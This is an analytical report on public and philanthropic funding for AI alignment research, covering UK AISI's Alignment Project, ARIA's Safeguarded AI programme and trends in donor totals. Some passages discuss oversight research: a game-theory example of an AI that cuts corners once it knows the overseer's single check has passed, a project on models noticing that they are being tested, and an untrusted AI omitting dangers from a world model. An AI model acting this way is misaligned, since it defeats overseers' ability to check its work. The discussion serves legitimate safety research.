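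UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes a two-stage application process. Applicants first sent a short form that described the problem in no more than 500 words, which leaves little room to explain a new mathematical idea. Institute staff judged the form on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team, and it had to pass on all five. The institute planned to answer within a week of the deadline, an ambitious schedule for 800 proposals.

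Shortlisted applicants then had about four weeks to write a full proposal with help from an expert the institute assigned. That expert could not sit on the panel that assessed the proposal. Theorists probably gained the most from this stage, because the institute employed people who could judge their proposals, including Geoffrey Irving, then its chief scientist, who had helped invent AI debate.

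The institute told applicants that it had no preference between theory and experiment, or between short-term and long-term research. But it required them to show how their findings would reach the people who build or regulate AI, which favoured projects with obvious users.

Yoshua Bengio sits on the project's advisory board, and his non-profit, LawZero, won one of the three grants that the institute used as examples in its announcement. The advisers UK AISI lists were there to guide the project's direction, and nothing suggests that they picked winners. The institute also promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first stage. LawZero might well have won without the connection, but the announcement would have been a good place to mention it.

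### How much of it was theory

Enough is public about eleven of the projects to sort them by the kind of work they do.

| Leaders | Subject | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Ben Van Roy, Stanford | A mathematical model of misalignment | Core |
| Dirk Bergemann (Yale), Stephen Morris (MIT) | Mechanism and information design | Core |
| Alex Smolin (Toulouse), Piotr Dworczak (Northwestern) | Misalignment and trust between people and AI | Core |
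| John Duchi, with Van Roy and Ramesh Johari, Stanford | Data needed to learn honest preferences | Mixed |
| Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli, Stanford | A more predictable training method | Mixed |
| LawZero, Montreal | An AI without goals of its own | Mixed |
| Zhijing Jin, Toronto | Guarantees for groups of AI agents | Mixed |
| Linglong Kong, Alberta | Whether later training can correct bad behaviour | Mixed |
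| Yonatan Kahn, Toronto | Simulated physics data for testing theories of learning | Mixed |
| Bei Jiang, Alberta | Estimating very rare failures | Mixed |
| Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko and Jonas Geiping, Tübingen | Whether models notice that someone is testing them | Experimental |

Smolin and Dworczak's grant is in the core group because of its title, as given in TSE's *Congratulations to Alex Smolin!* (2026), and because both men are economic theorists. Duchi's and Jin's grants could turn out to be core theory too.

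These eleven are not a fair sample of the 60. The institute picked three of them to show the range of its portfolio, and four are Canadian projects that CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, chose to present as applications of game theory, statistics and physics. Experimental projects are probably more common in the full list. An early paper from the experimental projects is *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), which acknowledges funding from both the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. It studies a method of training a model on documents about good behaviour partway through its training.

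There were therefore at least three core theory grants. At the average of £450,000, they would total about $1.8 million, as much as the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for core theory in all of 2025. The institute's announcement gives no amounts for individual projects, and these three may have totalled less because an economist needs less equipment than a laboratory.

The mixed projects vary considerably in how much mathematics they contain. Ordinary training adjusts a model step by step until it performs well, but nobody can predict which of many good solutions it will reach. Silverstein and Ganguli's method makes training follow a known probability distribution, so that in principle they can calculate where it is likely to end up. They will then test the method on larger models and see whether they can steer training towards solutions that are complex and aligned instead of simple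 and misaligned.

Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that Jiang will bring standard tools for rare events to language models, where testers seldom use them. Statisticians use such tools to estimate the odds of floods larger than any on record from the sizes of smaller ones. If a model fails dangerously once in a million conversations, a tester who tries 10,000 has a 99% chance of seeing no failure, yet a service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 100 failures daily. Kong, also at the University of Alberta, wants a statistical test of whether correcting a deployed model by further training can be trusted as a safeguard, according to Amii (2026), the institute to which both researchers belong.

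Most of these leaders are professors known for their work in another field. The project brought economists, statisticians and physicists into alignment research. None of the eleven grants went to the agent foundations groups that had lost their donors.

### Van Roy's model of misalignment

Van Roy's project aims to develop a general mathematical model of how training can produce an AI system that poses a catastrophic risk, according to Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*. His lecture notes, *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), open with King Midas, who wished that everything he touched would turn to gold and found that his food and his daughter did too. Training goes wrong in the same way when the reward, the score that it pushes a system to raise, differs from what the designers want. The danger he has in mind for the project is probably similar.

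A small calculation shows what mathematics could add. Suppose that training tries many possible behaviours and keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose also that one behaviour in 10,000 is disastrous but scores higher than any good one because of a flaw in the reward.

- If training tries 100 behaviours, it has about a 1% chance of finding a disastrous one.
- If it tries 10,000, the chance is 63%.
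- If it tries 100,000, it will almost certainly find one, and keep it.

The reward is the same in all three cases, and only the search becomes more thorough. A reward that worked well for weak systems may therefore fail badly for strong ones, and the earlier tests would not have revealed the problem.

A serious model has to replace these assumptions, because flaws in a reward are not scattered at random and real training changes a system gradually instead of trying behaviours one by one. The model should also show what lowers the risk, such as stopping the search early or asking people for more feedback along the way. It is unclear how to measure the figure of one in 10,000 for a real system, but a formula can show which quantities matter before anyone knows how to measure them, which helps experimenters decide what to look for.

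Duchi's project, which also involves Van Roy, studies what data an AI system would need to reflect people's honest preferences.

### Bergemann and Morris on rules and memory

Bergemann and Morris are economists who study mechanism design and information design. Mechanism design means choosing the rules of a game so that self-interested players do what the designer wants. For instance, in an auction where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, nobody gains by bidding less than the object is worth to them. Information design means choosing what each player knows while keeping the rules fixed.

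Their grant applies both ideas to AI systems. Part of it concerns how a system adapts to its users' preferences over time, and the drawbacks of that adaptation. Another part concerns "memory design", in which a developer decides what an AI system remembers, giving the designer of the game a new tool.

Suppose a system inclined to cut corners has ten tasks. Its overseer can check only one, picked at random. The system gains 1 point each time it cuts a corner unnoticed and loses 10 if the overseer catches it.

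If the developer wipes the system's memory after each task, the system can't tell whether the check has already happened. The chance of a check is one in ten on every task, so cutting a corner brings 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1 points on average, and the system does honest work on all ten tasks.

If the system remembers earlier tasks, it behaves well until the check, because each unchecked task makes it more likely that the next one will be checked. After the check, it knows there won't be another, so it cuts corners on all the remaining tasks, an average of 4.5 out of ten. The overseer's effort and the penalty are unchanged, and only the system's memory differs.

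The institute expects some ways of shaping AI behaviour to have no human counterpart, because an AI's memory can be wiped, unlike a worker's. But a system that forgets each task can't learn from it, and the project partly studies this trade-off between capability and safety. The reasoning also assumes that the system weighs gains against losses and that the penalty counts as a loss to it. Whether any current model fits this description is an open question that economic theory alone can't settle.

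### Could someone without an institution apply?

Independent researchers could apply to the Alignment Project but could not receive its money directly. Universities, non-profits and companies were eligible, and a project's leader needed an employment contract with one of them for the length of the grant. PhD students could lead only if their university employed them.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) softens this in two answers. Independent researchers with a good idea were welcome, and the institute would "usually" pair them with an organisation to receive and manage the grant. Elsewhere it says the institute would decide on pairings case by case. It does not say who the host organisations were or whether they would hire the researcher. All eleven projects in the table come from universities, research institutes or a non-profit.

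An independent researcher could also join a project as a paid consultant. The host organisation would sign the agreement, receive the money and pass on a share. The researcher would earn some income, but the research plan would be someone else's.

The payment terms were a further obstacle, because the institute paid monthly in arrears and only once the grantee had reported on agreed milestones. A theorist with a one-year grant of £60,000 starting on 1 January would receive the first £5,000 in February at the earliest, or in March if the paperwork took a month. The theorist would need £5,000 to £10,000 of savings to begin, and payments would stay a month or two behind until the end. A late milestone could make the wait longer. The institute would consider one payment in advance in exceptional circumstances.

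Such a delay hardly affects a large university, which pays salaries from its own funds. A host that employed the theorist would have to do the same. A small charity acting as a fiscal sponsor may not have the cash, and it would also carry the risk if the project failed, because the institute could then ask for part of the money back. Manifund, by contrast, could pay a grant into a person's bank account within a week.

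Grant length was less of a problem. The institute recommended four to six months for projects it funded itself and six to 24 months for the Alignment Project. ELLIS Institute (2026) announced that the team in Tübingen got two years of funding for five full-time researchers, or ten person-years. Two years is long by the standards of the other new funders, though it would not cover a PhD.

### The second round that did not open

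When the UK government announced the winners in February 2026, it promised a second round that summer. Its *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* described the £27 million as now "available", which suggested some was still to be spent.

By August the plan had changed. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026, though the institute expected to run other academic grant programmes. It also said that the first round had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects. The simplest explanation is that this round used all the money and a second would have needed new contributions from the partners, but the institute gave no reason.

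The change hurt the 740 or so unsuccessful applicants, whom the institute had told they could revise their proposals and try again. It also hurt current grantees, who can't count on a renewal. Projects that began in early 2026 and last six to 24 months will run out of money between the autumn of 2026 and early 2028. If the next programmes are academic ones, independent researchers may find them harder to enter than the Alignment Project was.

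### Canada, Australia and the United States

Canada's institute funds research through a C$27 million (about £15 million) programme run by CIFAR. According to Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, the programme's directors wanted to start with known and emerging AI risks rather than the possibility that a much more intelligent system could threaten human survival, which is the long-term worry behind much of agent foundations.

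The first ten projects each received C$100,000 for one year, enough to support up to two postdoctoral researchers (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). Two larger networks followed, one on fake evidence in courts and one on unequal treatment of languages. Counting the four Canadian projects in the Alignment Project, the programme had sixteen projects by February 2026. A further group that spring covered social questions such as misinformation and AI literacy.

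The four alignment projects each get C$165,000 (about £90,000) for one year, a fifth of the Alignment Project's average grant, and may be funded for a second year. Together they cost C$660,000 in the first year, about 2.4% of the Canadian programme's budget. At most one or two of them could count as core theory, so Canada added to the British effort without building a theory programme of its own.

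Australia's institute, part of its industry department, joined the Alignment Project as a backer in February 2026. The amount of its contribution is not public.

The American institute, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, tests models and works on standards. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. No part of the American government appears among the Alignment Project's backers, but the theorists Van Roy, Bergemann, Morris and Dworczak, who all work at American universities, received grants through a British ministry's programme.

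## What did ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme set out to do, and whom did it fund?

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is a British public body that funds ambitious research with a high risk of failure. When it became a partner in the Alignment Project, it was already running its own programme. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme has a budget of £59 million (about $79 million), more than twice the Alignment Project's total. Its first large set of grants went to mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists.

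ARIA copies the American defence research agency DARPA in giving a lot of power to individual programme directors. They usually serve three years, with a possible two-year extension, according to ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026). A director picks a broad field, publishes a thesis about what research could achieve there, asks for comments and then opens calls for proposals. ARIA expects its directors to manage projects closely, redirect them and end those that aren't working.

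The director of Safeguarded AI was David Dalrymple, a software engineer better known as davidad. Yoshua Bengio joined as scientific director in August 2024.

### A gatekeeper for AI

Dalrymple (2024) argued in *Safeguarded AI* that testing can reveal dangerous answers but provides little evidence that a model is safe, because users will try prompts that the testers never did. He wanted a guarantee that covered every situation the system could plausibly meet.

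*Guaranteed safe AI* is a family of approaches that aim at this. Dalrymple, Bengio and others defined it in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) by three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification describes which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right.

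Suppose an AI system decides when the electric cars in a neighbourhood charge. The cable feeding the area can carry 1,000 kilowatts, and each car draws 7.

- The world model covers the demand from homes. In any weather, homes use more than 650 kilowatts on at most one evening in 50, and more than 700 on at most one in 20,000.
- The specification requires that car charging overload the cable on fewer than one evening in 10,000.
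- The AI proposes charging 40 cars at once, which takes 280 kilowatts. The cable can overload only if homes use more than 720, so the chance is at most 1 in 20,000. The checker accepts the proof and the cars charge.
- The next evening the AI proposes 50 cars, or 350 kilowatts. Now the cable overloads if homes use more than 650, and the model promises only that this happens on no more than one evening in 50. The checker refuses.

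The AI failed to prove that charging 50 cars would meet the specification, though nobody has shown that doing so would violate it. Dalrymple called a safeguard that requires such a proof a "gatekeeper". In one version, the gatekeeper runs continuously and checks before each action that a simple backup controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards. If the check fails or takes too long, the backup takes over, since the previous check showed that it could still make the system safe.

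A trial would need about 82 years of evenings without an overload to give 95% confidence that the system meets this specification.

Dalrymple's own example of a specification also compares the outcome with what would have happened if the AI had not acted. It counts only harm to people who would otherwise have been unharmed, so an overload that the homes would have caused by themselves would not count against the charging system.

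This example is a simplified version of SAGEflex, a project ARIA funded to coordinate millions of electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on Britain's grid (University of Oxford, 2025). Small changes in when these devices run could free up as much energy as several big power plants, but a central controller could not manage so many of them.

### How a proof can limit a probability

Real systems are too complicated for the arithmetic above. One method Dalrymple listed is easier to understand through a gambling example. A gambler who starts with £1, never borrows, and plays only fair or losing games will hold at most £1 on average at any later time. The chance of ever reaching £10,000 is therefore at most 1 in 10,000, whichever of these games they play.

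To use this for safety, someone gives every possible state of the system a score of zero or more. The starting state scores 1, every disastrous state scores at least 10,000, and the AI's actions never raise the score on average. The chance of ever reaching disaster is then at most 1 in 10,000. Mathematicians call such a score a supermartingale, and it is a kind of proof certificate.

Finding a suitable score for a system steered by a neural network can be extremely hard, but checking one is much easier because the checker only has to confirm the three conditions. A powerful but untrusted AI can therefore search for a score, and a small program that people have verified can check it.

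### The calls and the money

Dalrymple split the work into technical areas and opened separate calls for them. The table gives the four calls with announced budgets.

| Area | What it was to produce | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | Mathematical languages for models, specifications and proofs | Up to £3.5M for the first year | 22 teams funded |
| Software platform | A database, a proof checker and interfaces for people | £14.2M | Three to six teams expected |
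| Machine learning | AI that builds models, finds proofs and learns to control systems safely | £18M | ARIA cancelled the main grant in 2025 |
| Applications, first phase | Requirements and trial designs for particular industries | £5.4M | ARIA dropped the second phase |

The theory figure comes from Innovate UK KTN's *Safeguarded AI*, the platform figure from Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, and the applications figure from Funds for Companies, a site that reposts funding calls. The four figures total £41.1 million. The rest of the £59 million had to cover everything else, including later years of theory.

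ARIA also funded six teams to work on social questions, such as who should decide what risk is acceptable. Four of the teams came from non-profits, including the Institute for Law & AI. Markus Brill at Warwick is using social choice theory, the mathematics of voting, to combine different people's safety preferences into one specification.

In response to comments on the draft thesis, Dalrymple moved the call on applications from last to second so that the theorists would know early what industries needed.

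### Who received the theory grants

ARIA expected to make 10 to 16 theory awards and made 22. Find a Tender, the government's procurement site, has a 2024 notice for a 12-month Safeguarded AI contract worth £2.9 million before VAT. With VAT, that is about £3.5 million, the same amount as the theory call, so the notice is probably for that call. If so, the awards averaged between £130,000 and £160,000 for the first year, depending on whether VAT is included.

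Nearly all 22 projects count as core theory. First-year funding was between $3.9 million and $4.7 million, more than twice what the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended for core theory in 2025.

About ten of the project titles listed in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* come from category theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how things combine. Dalrymple wanted models from different fields to fit together. A lockdown changes the demand for electricity, for example, so a model of an epidemic should connect to a model of the grid without anyone rewriting either. David Jaz Myers of Topos Research UK works on a general theory of such systems, and Paweł Sobociński in Tallinn works on a diagram language for probability.

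A second group, including Sam Staton at Oxford and the team of Vineet Rajani and Dominic Orchard at Kent, works on probabilistic semantics. They define exactly what a program or model with random steps means, so that proofs about it can be valid. Others develop the proofs themselves. Mirco Giacobbe at Birmingham studies supermartingale certificates for specifications of behaviour over time, and Ekaterina Komendantskaya and Robert Atkey are designing a logic for verifying machine learning.

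Only one project, Vanessa Kosoy's "Learning-Theoretic AI Safety", clearly belongs to agent foundations. ARIA funded it through ALTER, which Lightspeed Grants had also supported. Most of the other theorists came from computer science departments where logic and category theory were already established. So the programme was a very large source of money for theory, but it did little for the people who had lost their funders after 2022.

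The terms also differed from those of a philanthropic grant. Dalrymple wanted the theorists to produce one shared document, a dissertation-length definition of the languages. He expected them to change problems every quarter or even every month if needed, and judged them largely by how much they built on each other's results. These terms suited mathematicians who were happy to join a common project, but someone with their own research agenda, such as Thane Ruthenis, would have had to give up much of it.

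### Individuals and small groups

ARIA can fund individuals, teams and companies directly, and six of the 22 theory projects were based outside universities.

| Recipient | Type | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| David Corfield | Independent researcher | Active |
| Matteo Capucci | Independent researcher | Active |
| Topos Research UK | Non-profit | Active |
| Vanessa Kosoy, ALTER | Non-profit | Closed |
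| Glasgow Lab for AI Verification (GLAIVE) | Non-profit | Closed |
| Hashberg | Company | Closed |

The programme's funding prompted the Topos Institute to open its British office and led to the founding of GLAIVE, according to ARIA's *Introducing our R&D Creators + a deep dive on Scaling Compute* (2024).

By August 2026 three of these six projects had closed, compared with four of the 16 at universities. ARIA doesn't give reasons on its list, and a closed project may have finished its work. The numbers are too small to show that projects outside universities fared worse. Still, GLAIVE has lost the grant that led to its creation, and the only agent foundations project has ended.

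Corfield and Capucci are the clearest exceptions to the rule that government money goes to employers. The Alignment Project would have required them to have a host organisation. But two people are few for a programme of this size, and both specialise in category theory, the branch of mathematics that Dalrymple had chosen as a foundation.

### Why ARIA changed the programme

The largest single grant was to go to the machine learning area. ARIA paid for up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, and one non-profit would then receive £18 million to work from early 2026 until the end of 2027. The work was to be secret because Dalrymple thought that methods for training AI to meet any specification could also help people misuse it.

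ARIA stopped the selection in 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought AI companies would soon develop many of the abilities he needed without ARIA's help. He had told colleagues he would more likely than not fund nobody, and ARIA's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" The chief executive agreed.

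The decision was unusually quick and frank for a public funder, and it saved £18 million that might have gone to something the market would supply anyway. But it hurt the teams that had spent months on proposals.

ARIA then cancelled the second phase of the applications area, in which a few teams would have deployed safeguarded AI in industry, and turned to cybersecurity. It let existing projects run to their planned end and considered extending a few. For one of these projects, the start-up HASH had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains.

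ARIA said the original plan had depended on a hypothesis that proved false. Dalrymple had hoped to show that companies could offer powerful AI only through controlled, verified applications, which would be safer than a general-purpose chat service. By 2026, companies were already selling powerful models with dangerous uses to the public.

By the end of April 2026, Dalrymple had handed the programme to Nora Ammann, who had helped run it from the start, and had become its technical adviser. Dalrymple had served almost three years, the normal term, and ARIA presented the handover as part of its model, with no suggestion of a dispute. Ammann had earlier founded PIBBSS, now called Principles of Intelligence, one of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's larger grantees.

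Ammann's new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, followed in May. She moved the £18 million into the mathematical tools and the software platform. She gave as a further reason that governments had become less likely to agree in time that powerful AI should run only behind gatekeepers. The largest hopes in the original thesis had depended on such an agreement. Dalrymple had argued that countries might accept it if the method could be ready within 15 years and deliver more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI along the way.

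Ammann's version of Safeguarded AI has the more modest aim of making society harder to damage. AI agents now write software much faster than people can check it, and she wants the agents to also prove that it is correct. The programme therefore now focuses more on giving people better-protected software and infrastructure in a world where powerful AI is already loose than on putting a checker between a powerful AI and the world.

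The tools that theorists were designing now have more funding, but by May 2026 ARIA had committed all the funds for that area and had money left only for applications. A cybersecurity call closed on 1 July. Another now runs continuously, with quarterly reviews, for teams that build secure software with machine-checked proofs in eight-week cycles, though ARIA warns that it may make no awards in some quarters. No theory call is open, and the programme ends in December 2027.

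### Can anyone model the world well enough?

Dalrymple organised his thesis around the objections he expected. The most basic was that nobody can state mathematically what it means to be safe in the real world, partly because a model of the world can be wrong. In the charging example, a bus company might open a depot on the same cable without anyone updating the model, and the cable would burn out even though the proof was still correct.

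He replied that the model has to be cautious, not exact. If homes really use between 400 and 600 kilowatts, a model that allows for 300 to 700 still gives valid guarantees, though it permits fewer cars. The model can also leave some questions open, without assigning probabilities to the answers, and the proof must then hold whichever answer is true. AI systems would do much of the modelling, with experts checking every change. A monitor would compare readings from the real cable with the model and raise an alarm if they diverged.

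These are good answers for a power grid, because engineers understand the physics and the difficulty is mostly the number of parts. Dalrymple's criteria for an early application excluded problems that lack a solid scientific understanding or where tiny changes can have overwhelming effects. An AI that advises a politician or negotiates with strangers fails both criteria. His method is therefore least applicable to the general-purpose systems that most worry alignment researchers, at least until someone can model people.

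The monitor is also weaker than it sounds. It can catch load that grows gradually, as when a new bus depot adds one bus a week, but it can't do much if the first unusual reading is the overload.

### Can anyone write the specification?

A charging system that never charges a car meets the safety specification. Dalrymple wanted specifications of success as well as safety, which deals with this case, but each addition requires a decision, such as what counts as harm. If the gatekeeper refuses to charge a car and its owner can't drive to hospital, the AI has harmed no one compared with doing nothing. Many people would say it has harmed the owner, and no proof can settle that disagreement.

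Ammann takes this problem more seriously than the first thesis did. She argues that as AI takes over the search for proofs, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Her programme funds interfaces that show people the odd cases and hidden assumptions in a specification, and research on how groups with different interests can agree on one. She also points out that a proof is of little use to a regulator who can't tell whether it applies to the system actually in use. None of this shows that people will write good specifications, but the programme is funding work on the difficult part.

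Critics can also object that the plan relies on AI to make AI safe. An untrustworthy system that helps write the world model could leave out a danger it means to exploit. Dalrymple's design limited AI systems helping with models and specifications to roughly human ability, so that people could review their work, and allowed much stronger ones only where a checker would catch their errors. Ammann lists the question as unresolved. How much AI can contribute depends on how reliable it is, and she is still asking whether to assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

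### What progress in computer-checked proof changes

In 2024, many people doubted that anyone could find the proofs at a reasonable cost, but that objection is now much weaker. Ammann's reading list includes a 2025 *Nature* paper on AI that wrote computer-checked proofs at the level of the mathematics Olympiad, and AI has since gone far beyond that level. Dalrymple cited such progress when he cancelled the machine learning grant.

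He also thought companies could use ARIA's free tools to train their models, which would then become better at using the tools. A model trained to pass tests can learn to handle only the tested cases, whereas a proof checker requires the program to be correct in every case.

Better proof search does much less to answer the other objections. The statement of a famous theorem is usually short enough for mathematicians to read and agree on before anyone proves it. A specification for a national grid might run to thousands of pages, and an AI's proof that a system meets it would not show that the specification describes what people want.

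This helps to explain why ARIA chose cybersecurity. A world model for software mostly describes the programming language and the processor, both of which people designed, and "an attacker can't read this memory" is easier to write down than "nobody gets hurt". There was also a precedent in a DARPA programme led by Kathleen Fisher, who became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026. Its verified software withstood sustained attacks by experts, including on a helicopter with a crew, but the proofs took too much human labour for wide use. AI can now supply much of that labour. However, both objections were already weakest for software, and ARIA has not yet shown that the method works for a power grid.

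## How much of the money was additional?

ARIA's £59 million is the largest sum announced by any of the new funders, but at least £18 million of it still had no recipient at the end of 2025. A funder announces a budget, then recommends or awards grants from it, and later pays them. The sum can shrink or move into another year at each step.

The year columns in the table below show how much each funder recommended or awarded, in millions of dollars, with pounds converted at about $1.34. A dash means there were no grants or no figure is public.

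| Funder | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Announced budget | Paid, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 33 | 41 | 35 | — | 6.7 when the 2025 list came out |
| Lightspeed Grants | 9.6 | — | — | 5 | — |
| Manifund regranting | 1.8 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 5.5 | 5.1 since 2023 |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | — | 7, including 2023 | 15 | — | 1.75 in 2025, through Manifund |
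| AI Safety Fund | — | — | 5 | 10 | — |
| Schmidt Sciences | — | — | 10 | 10 | — |
| UK AISI | — | 5 | — | 20 | — |
| ARIA | — | 4 | — | 79 | — |
| Total | 44 | 58 | 67 | | |

Several entries are rough. Manifund's figures for 2023 and 2024 are the budgets it gave its regrantors. UK AISI's $5 million is the most its Systemic Safety Grants could have cost, counted in the year the programme opened. The Alignment Project has no award in the table because the institute chose the winners in 2026. ARIA's $4 million covers only the first year of theory, so the totals leave out some public money. They also leave out the AI Safety Fund's first round, which has no published total. But they include the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants for biosecurity, longevity and other subjects, which made up about 14% of its 2025 round.

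### The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund

JueYan Zhang, a former portfolio manager at BlackRock, founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) in 2023 to pool money from several donors and fill urgent gaps quickly. The fund has about one full-time staff member and no application form. It says it has raised more than $30 million and made over 150 grants.

The $15 million for 2025 is an estimate from Manifund, which keeps a database of AI safety grants. The database puts AISTOF's giving at $47 million up to November 2026, but only 9% of that is itemised. The $47 million is also hard to reconcile with the $30 million Zhang said he had raised, unless he has raised a good deal more since. The best-documented part of his 2025 giving is 17 grants made through Manifund, worth $1.75 million. If those were all he made, the new funders' total for 2025 would fall from $67 million to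 about $54 million.

### Why the totals mislead

Even a careful funder can publish several totals for the same grants. *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) covers 16 months of grants from the LTFF. Its headline total is $12.6 million, but the fund recommended $13.0 million and paid out $12.16 million.

The gap can be much wider on the day of an announcement. When the Survival and Flourishing Fund published its $34.33 million of recommendations for 2025, it had already paid $6.15 million of that as Speculation Grants, and a further $0.59 million in advances that exceeded the final recommendations. Another $18.42 million was still to be paid. Nearly all the rest was matching pledges, which grantees might not collect in full.

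Matching pledges also make it harder to tell which money is additional. Suppose a donor who would have given MIRI $1,000 anyway unlocks $1,000 of Tallinn's money. The donor's gift is not additional, yet the S-process had already favoured MIRI for the outside money it would bring in.

Multi-year grants distort comparisons between years, and the biggest examples come from Coefficient Giving. In September 2025 it recommended $28.7 million over three years for FAR AI, according to Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*. It also gave a three-year grant of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organisation. Both sums count in full toward 2025, though the recipients will spend most of the money later. BlueDot has since become a grantmaker and had given away about $9 million by November 2026, so adding its grants to Coefficient's may count some dollars twice.

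The totals for past years also keep changing. Over two weeks in September 2026, the 2025 total for one of Coefficient's funds fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because staff re-dated or reclassified some grants.

### The same donors in different funds

Tallinn was the only funder of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main rounds in 2024 and 2025. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute also funded the main rounds, and it paid for four of the listed grants in the second half of that year, worth $1.55 million.

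Jaan Tallinn, who gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, was also the main donor to Lightspeed Grants, which may have replaced some of what he would otherwise have given through the fund. The fund distributed $21 million in the first half of 2023. In the second half, the fund and Lightspeed together distributed $21.29 million. The fund itself recommended $9.16 million of that, near the bottom of its estimate of $9 million to $21 million. It set its amounts after Lightspeed's, to avoid giving too much to people who had applied to both.

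Tallinn may have planned to give about $21 million in each half-year. If so, Lightspeed added almost no money, although it reached many individuals whom the fund could not easily pay. But the fund had distributed only $10 million in the second half of 2022, so he could just as well have planned a smaller round and added Lightspeed on top. Lightspeed may therefore have added anything from nothing to nearly all of the $9.62 million it recommended.

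Some of his money went to other grantmakers. In 2023 the LTFF received $564,000 through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $198,000 through Lightspeed. In 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a spin-off from the LTFF. It also recommended $522,000 for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, and $90,000 for Manifund. These grants total $1.9 million, so counting them twice inflates the combined totals only slightly.

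Money can pass through more than two funders. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund is putting about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons. If any of Tallinn's $530,000 is part of that sum, the same dollars could be counted three times, as a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a contribution from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund and a grant from Lightcone Commons.

Manifund's own donors are harder to trace. One anonymous donor supplied most of the 2023 budgets, and Manifund names no donors for the other pools in its funder bulletin. The Survival and Flourishing Fund sent $1.24 million to Manifund's parent charity in early 2023, but its *SFF-2023-H1 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2023) shows that the grant was for Manifold Markets, a prediction-market company. A tally by receiving charity would wrongly count this grant as regranting money.

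The Alignment Project's funding is the hardest to separate from other funders' money. ARIA, Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF all back it but have not published their shares, so the table may already count part of its pool in their totals. The taxpayers' share is the clearest case of additional money because it did not come from any of the field's existing donors.

### An estimate of the new money

One way to estimate the additional money is to subtract what the same donors were giving before. The Survival and Flourishing Fund distributed about $19 million in 2021 and $18 million in 2022. If Tallinn would otherwise have kept giving $18 million a year, the additional money was about $26 million in 2023, $40 million in 2024 and $49 million in 2025.

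The assumption that the growth was new money is plausible but impossible to check. The fund distributed more than twice its $10 million estimate in its first round after the FTX collapse and exceeded its estimates in most later rounds, so Tallinn evidently was not just moving money around within a fixed budget. But he might have given more as AI advanced, whether or not other donors had disappeared. The 2025 estimate also depends heavily on AISTOF. With only AISTOF's documented grants included, the additional money that year was about $36 million.

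Both figures are below the $62.1 million that Open Philanthropy gave in 2022 for technical work other than evaluations. They also include policy, advocacy and evaluations, so the shortfall in technical research was larger than the difference between the totals.

### Did the field depend less on one donor?

The largest increase came from Coefficient Giving, the donor that had left the gap. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and field-building (training people and setting up organisations). The rise of $183 million is nearly four times the new funders' additional money in 2025. These figures cover a wider range of work than the $62.1 million, and Coefficient does not say how much of the money went to alignment research.

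Coefficient's public database gives slightly different figures for 2025, with $324 million from its main AI fund and $85 million from its fund for catastrophic risks in general, or $409 million together. Manifund has 2025 figures for seven other grantmakers, including Longview ($60 million) and Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit ($30 million). The eight grantmakers gave about $566 million in total, 72% of it from Coefficient. Without the catastrophic risks fund, Coefficient's share is 67%.

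Todd had estimated that Good Ventures supplied more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety, so funding was no less concentrated in 2025 and may well have been more so. Including public money makes little difference. Even if all of ARIA's $79 million and the Alignment Project's $36 million were counted in 2025, Coefficient would still have provided about 60% of the total.

However, Coefficient Giving also directs money from donors other than Good Ventures. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that Coefficient directed over $1 billion across all causes in 2025 and more than doubled the funding from other donors. The field could therefore depend a little less on one couple's fortune but more on one group of grantmakers. Dependence on the grantmakers is worse for a theorist they have turned down.

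An organisation can list several funders and still get most of its money from one. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the organisation's principal supporters, but Coefficient's $28.7 million grant would account for most of the total. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $919,000, of which $719,000 was a matching pledge.

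Coefficient is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone, as much as in the whole of 2025. Other funders also expect to grow, and Manifund estimates that Coefficient's share would drop to about 54%. The largest part of that drop comes from the $250 million expected from the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Without that money, Coefficient's share would be about 62%. The foundation had not published a list of its AI grants by 1 November.

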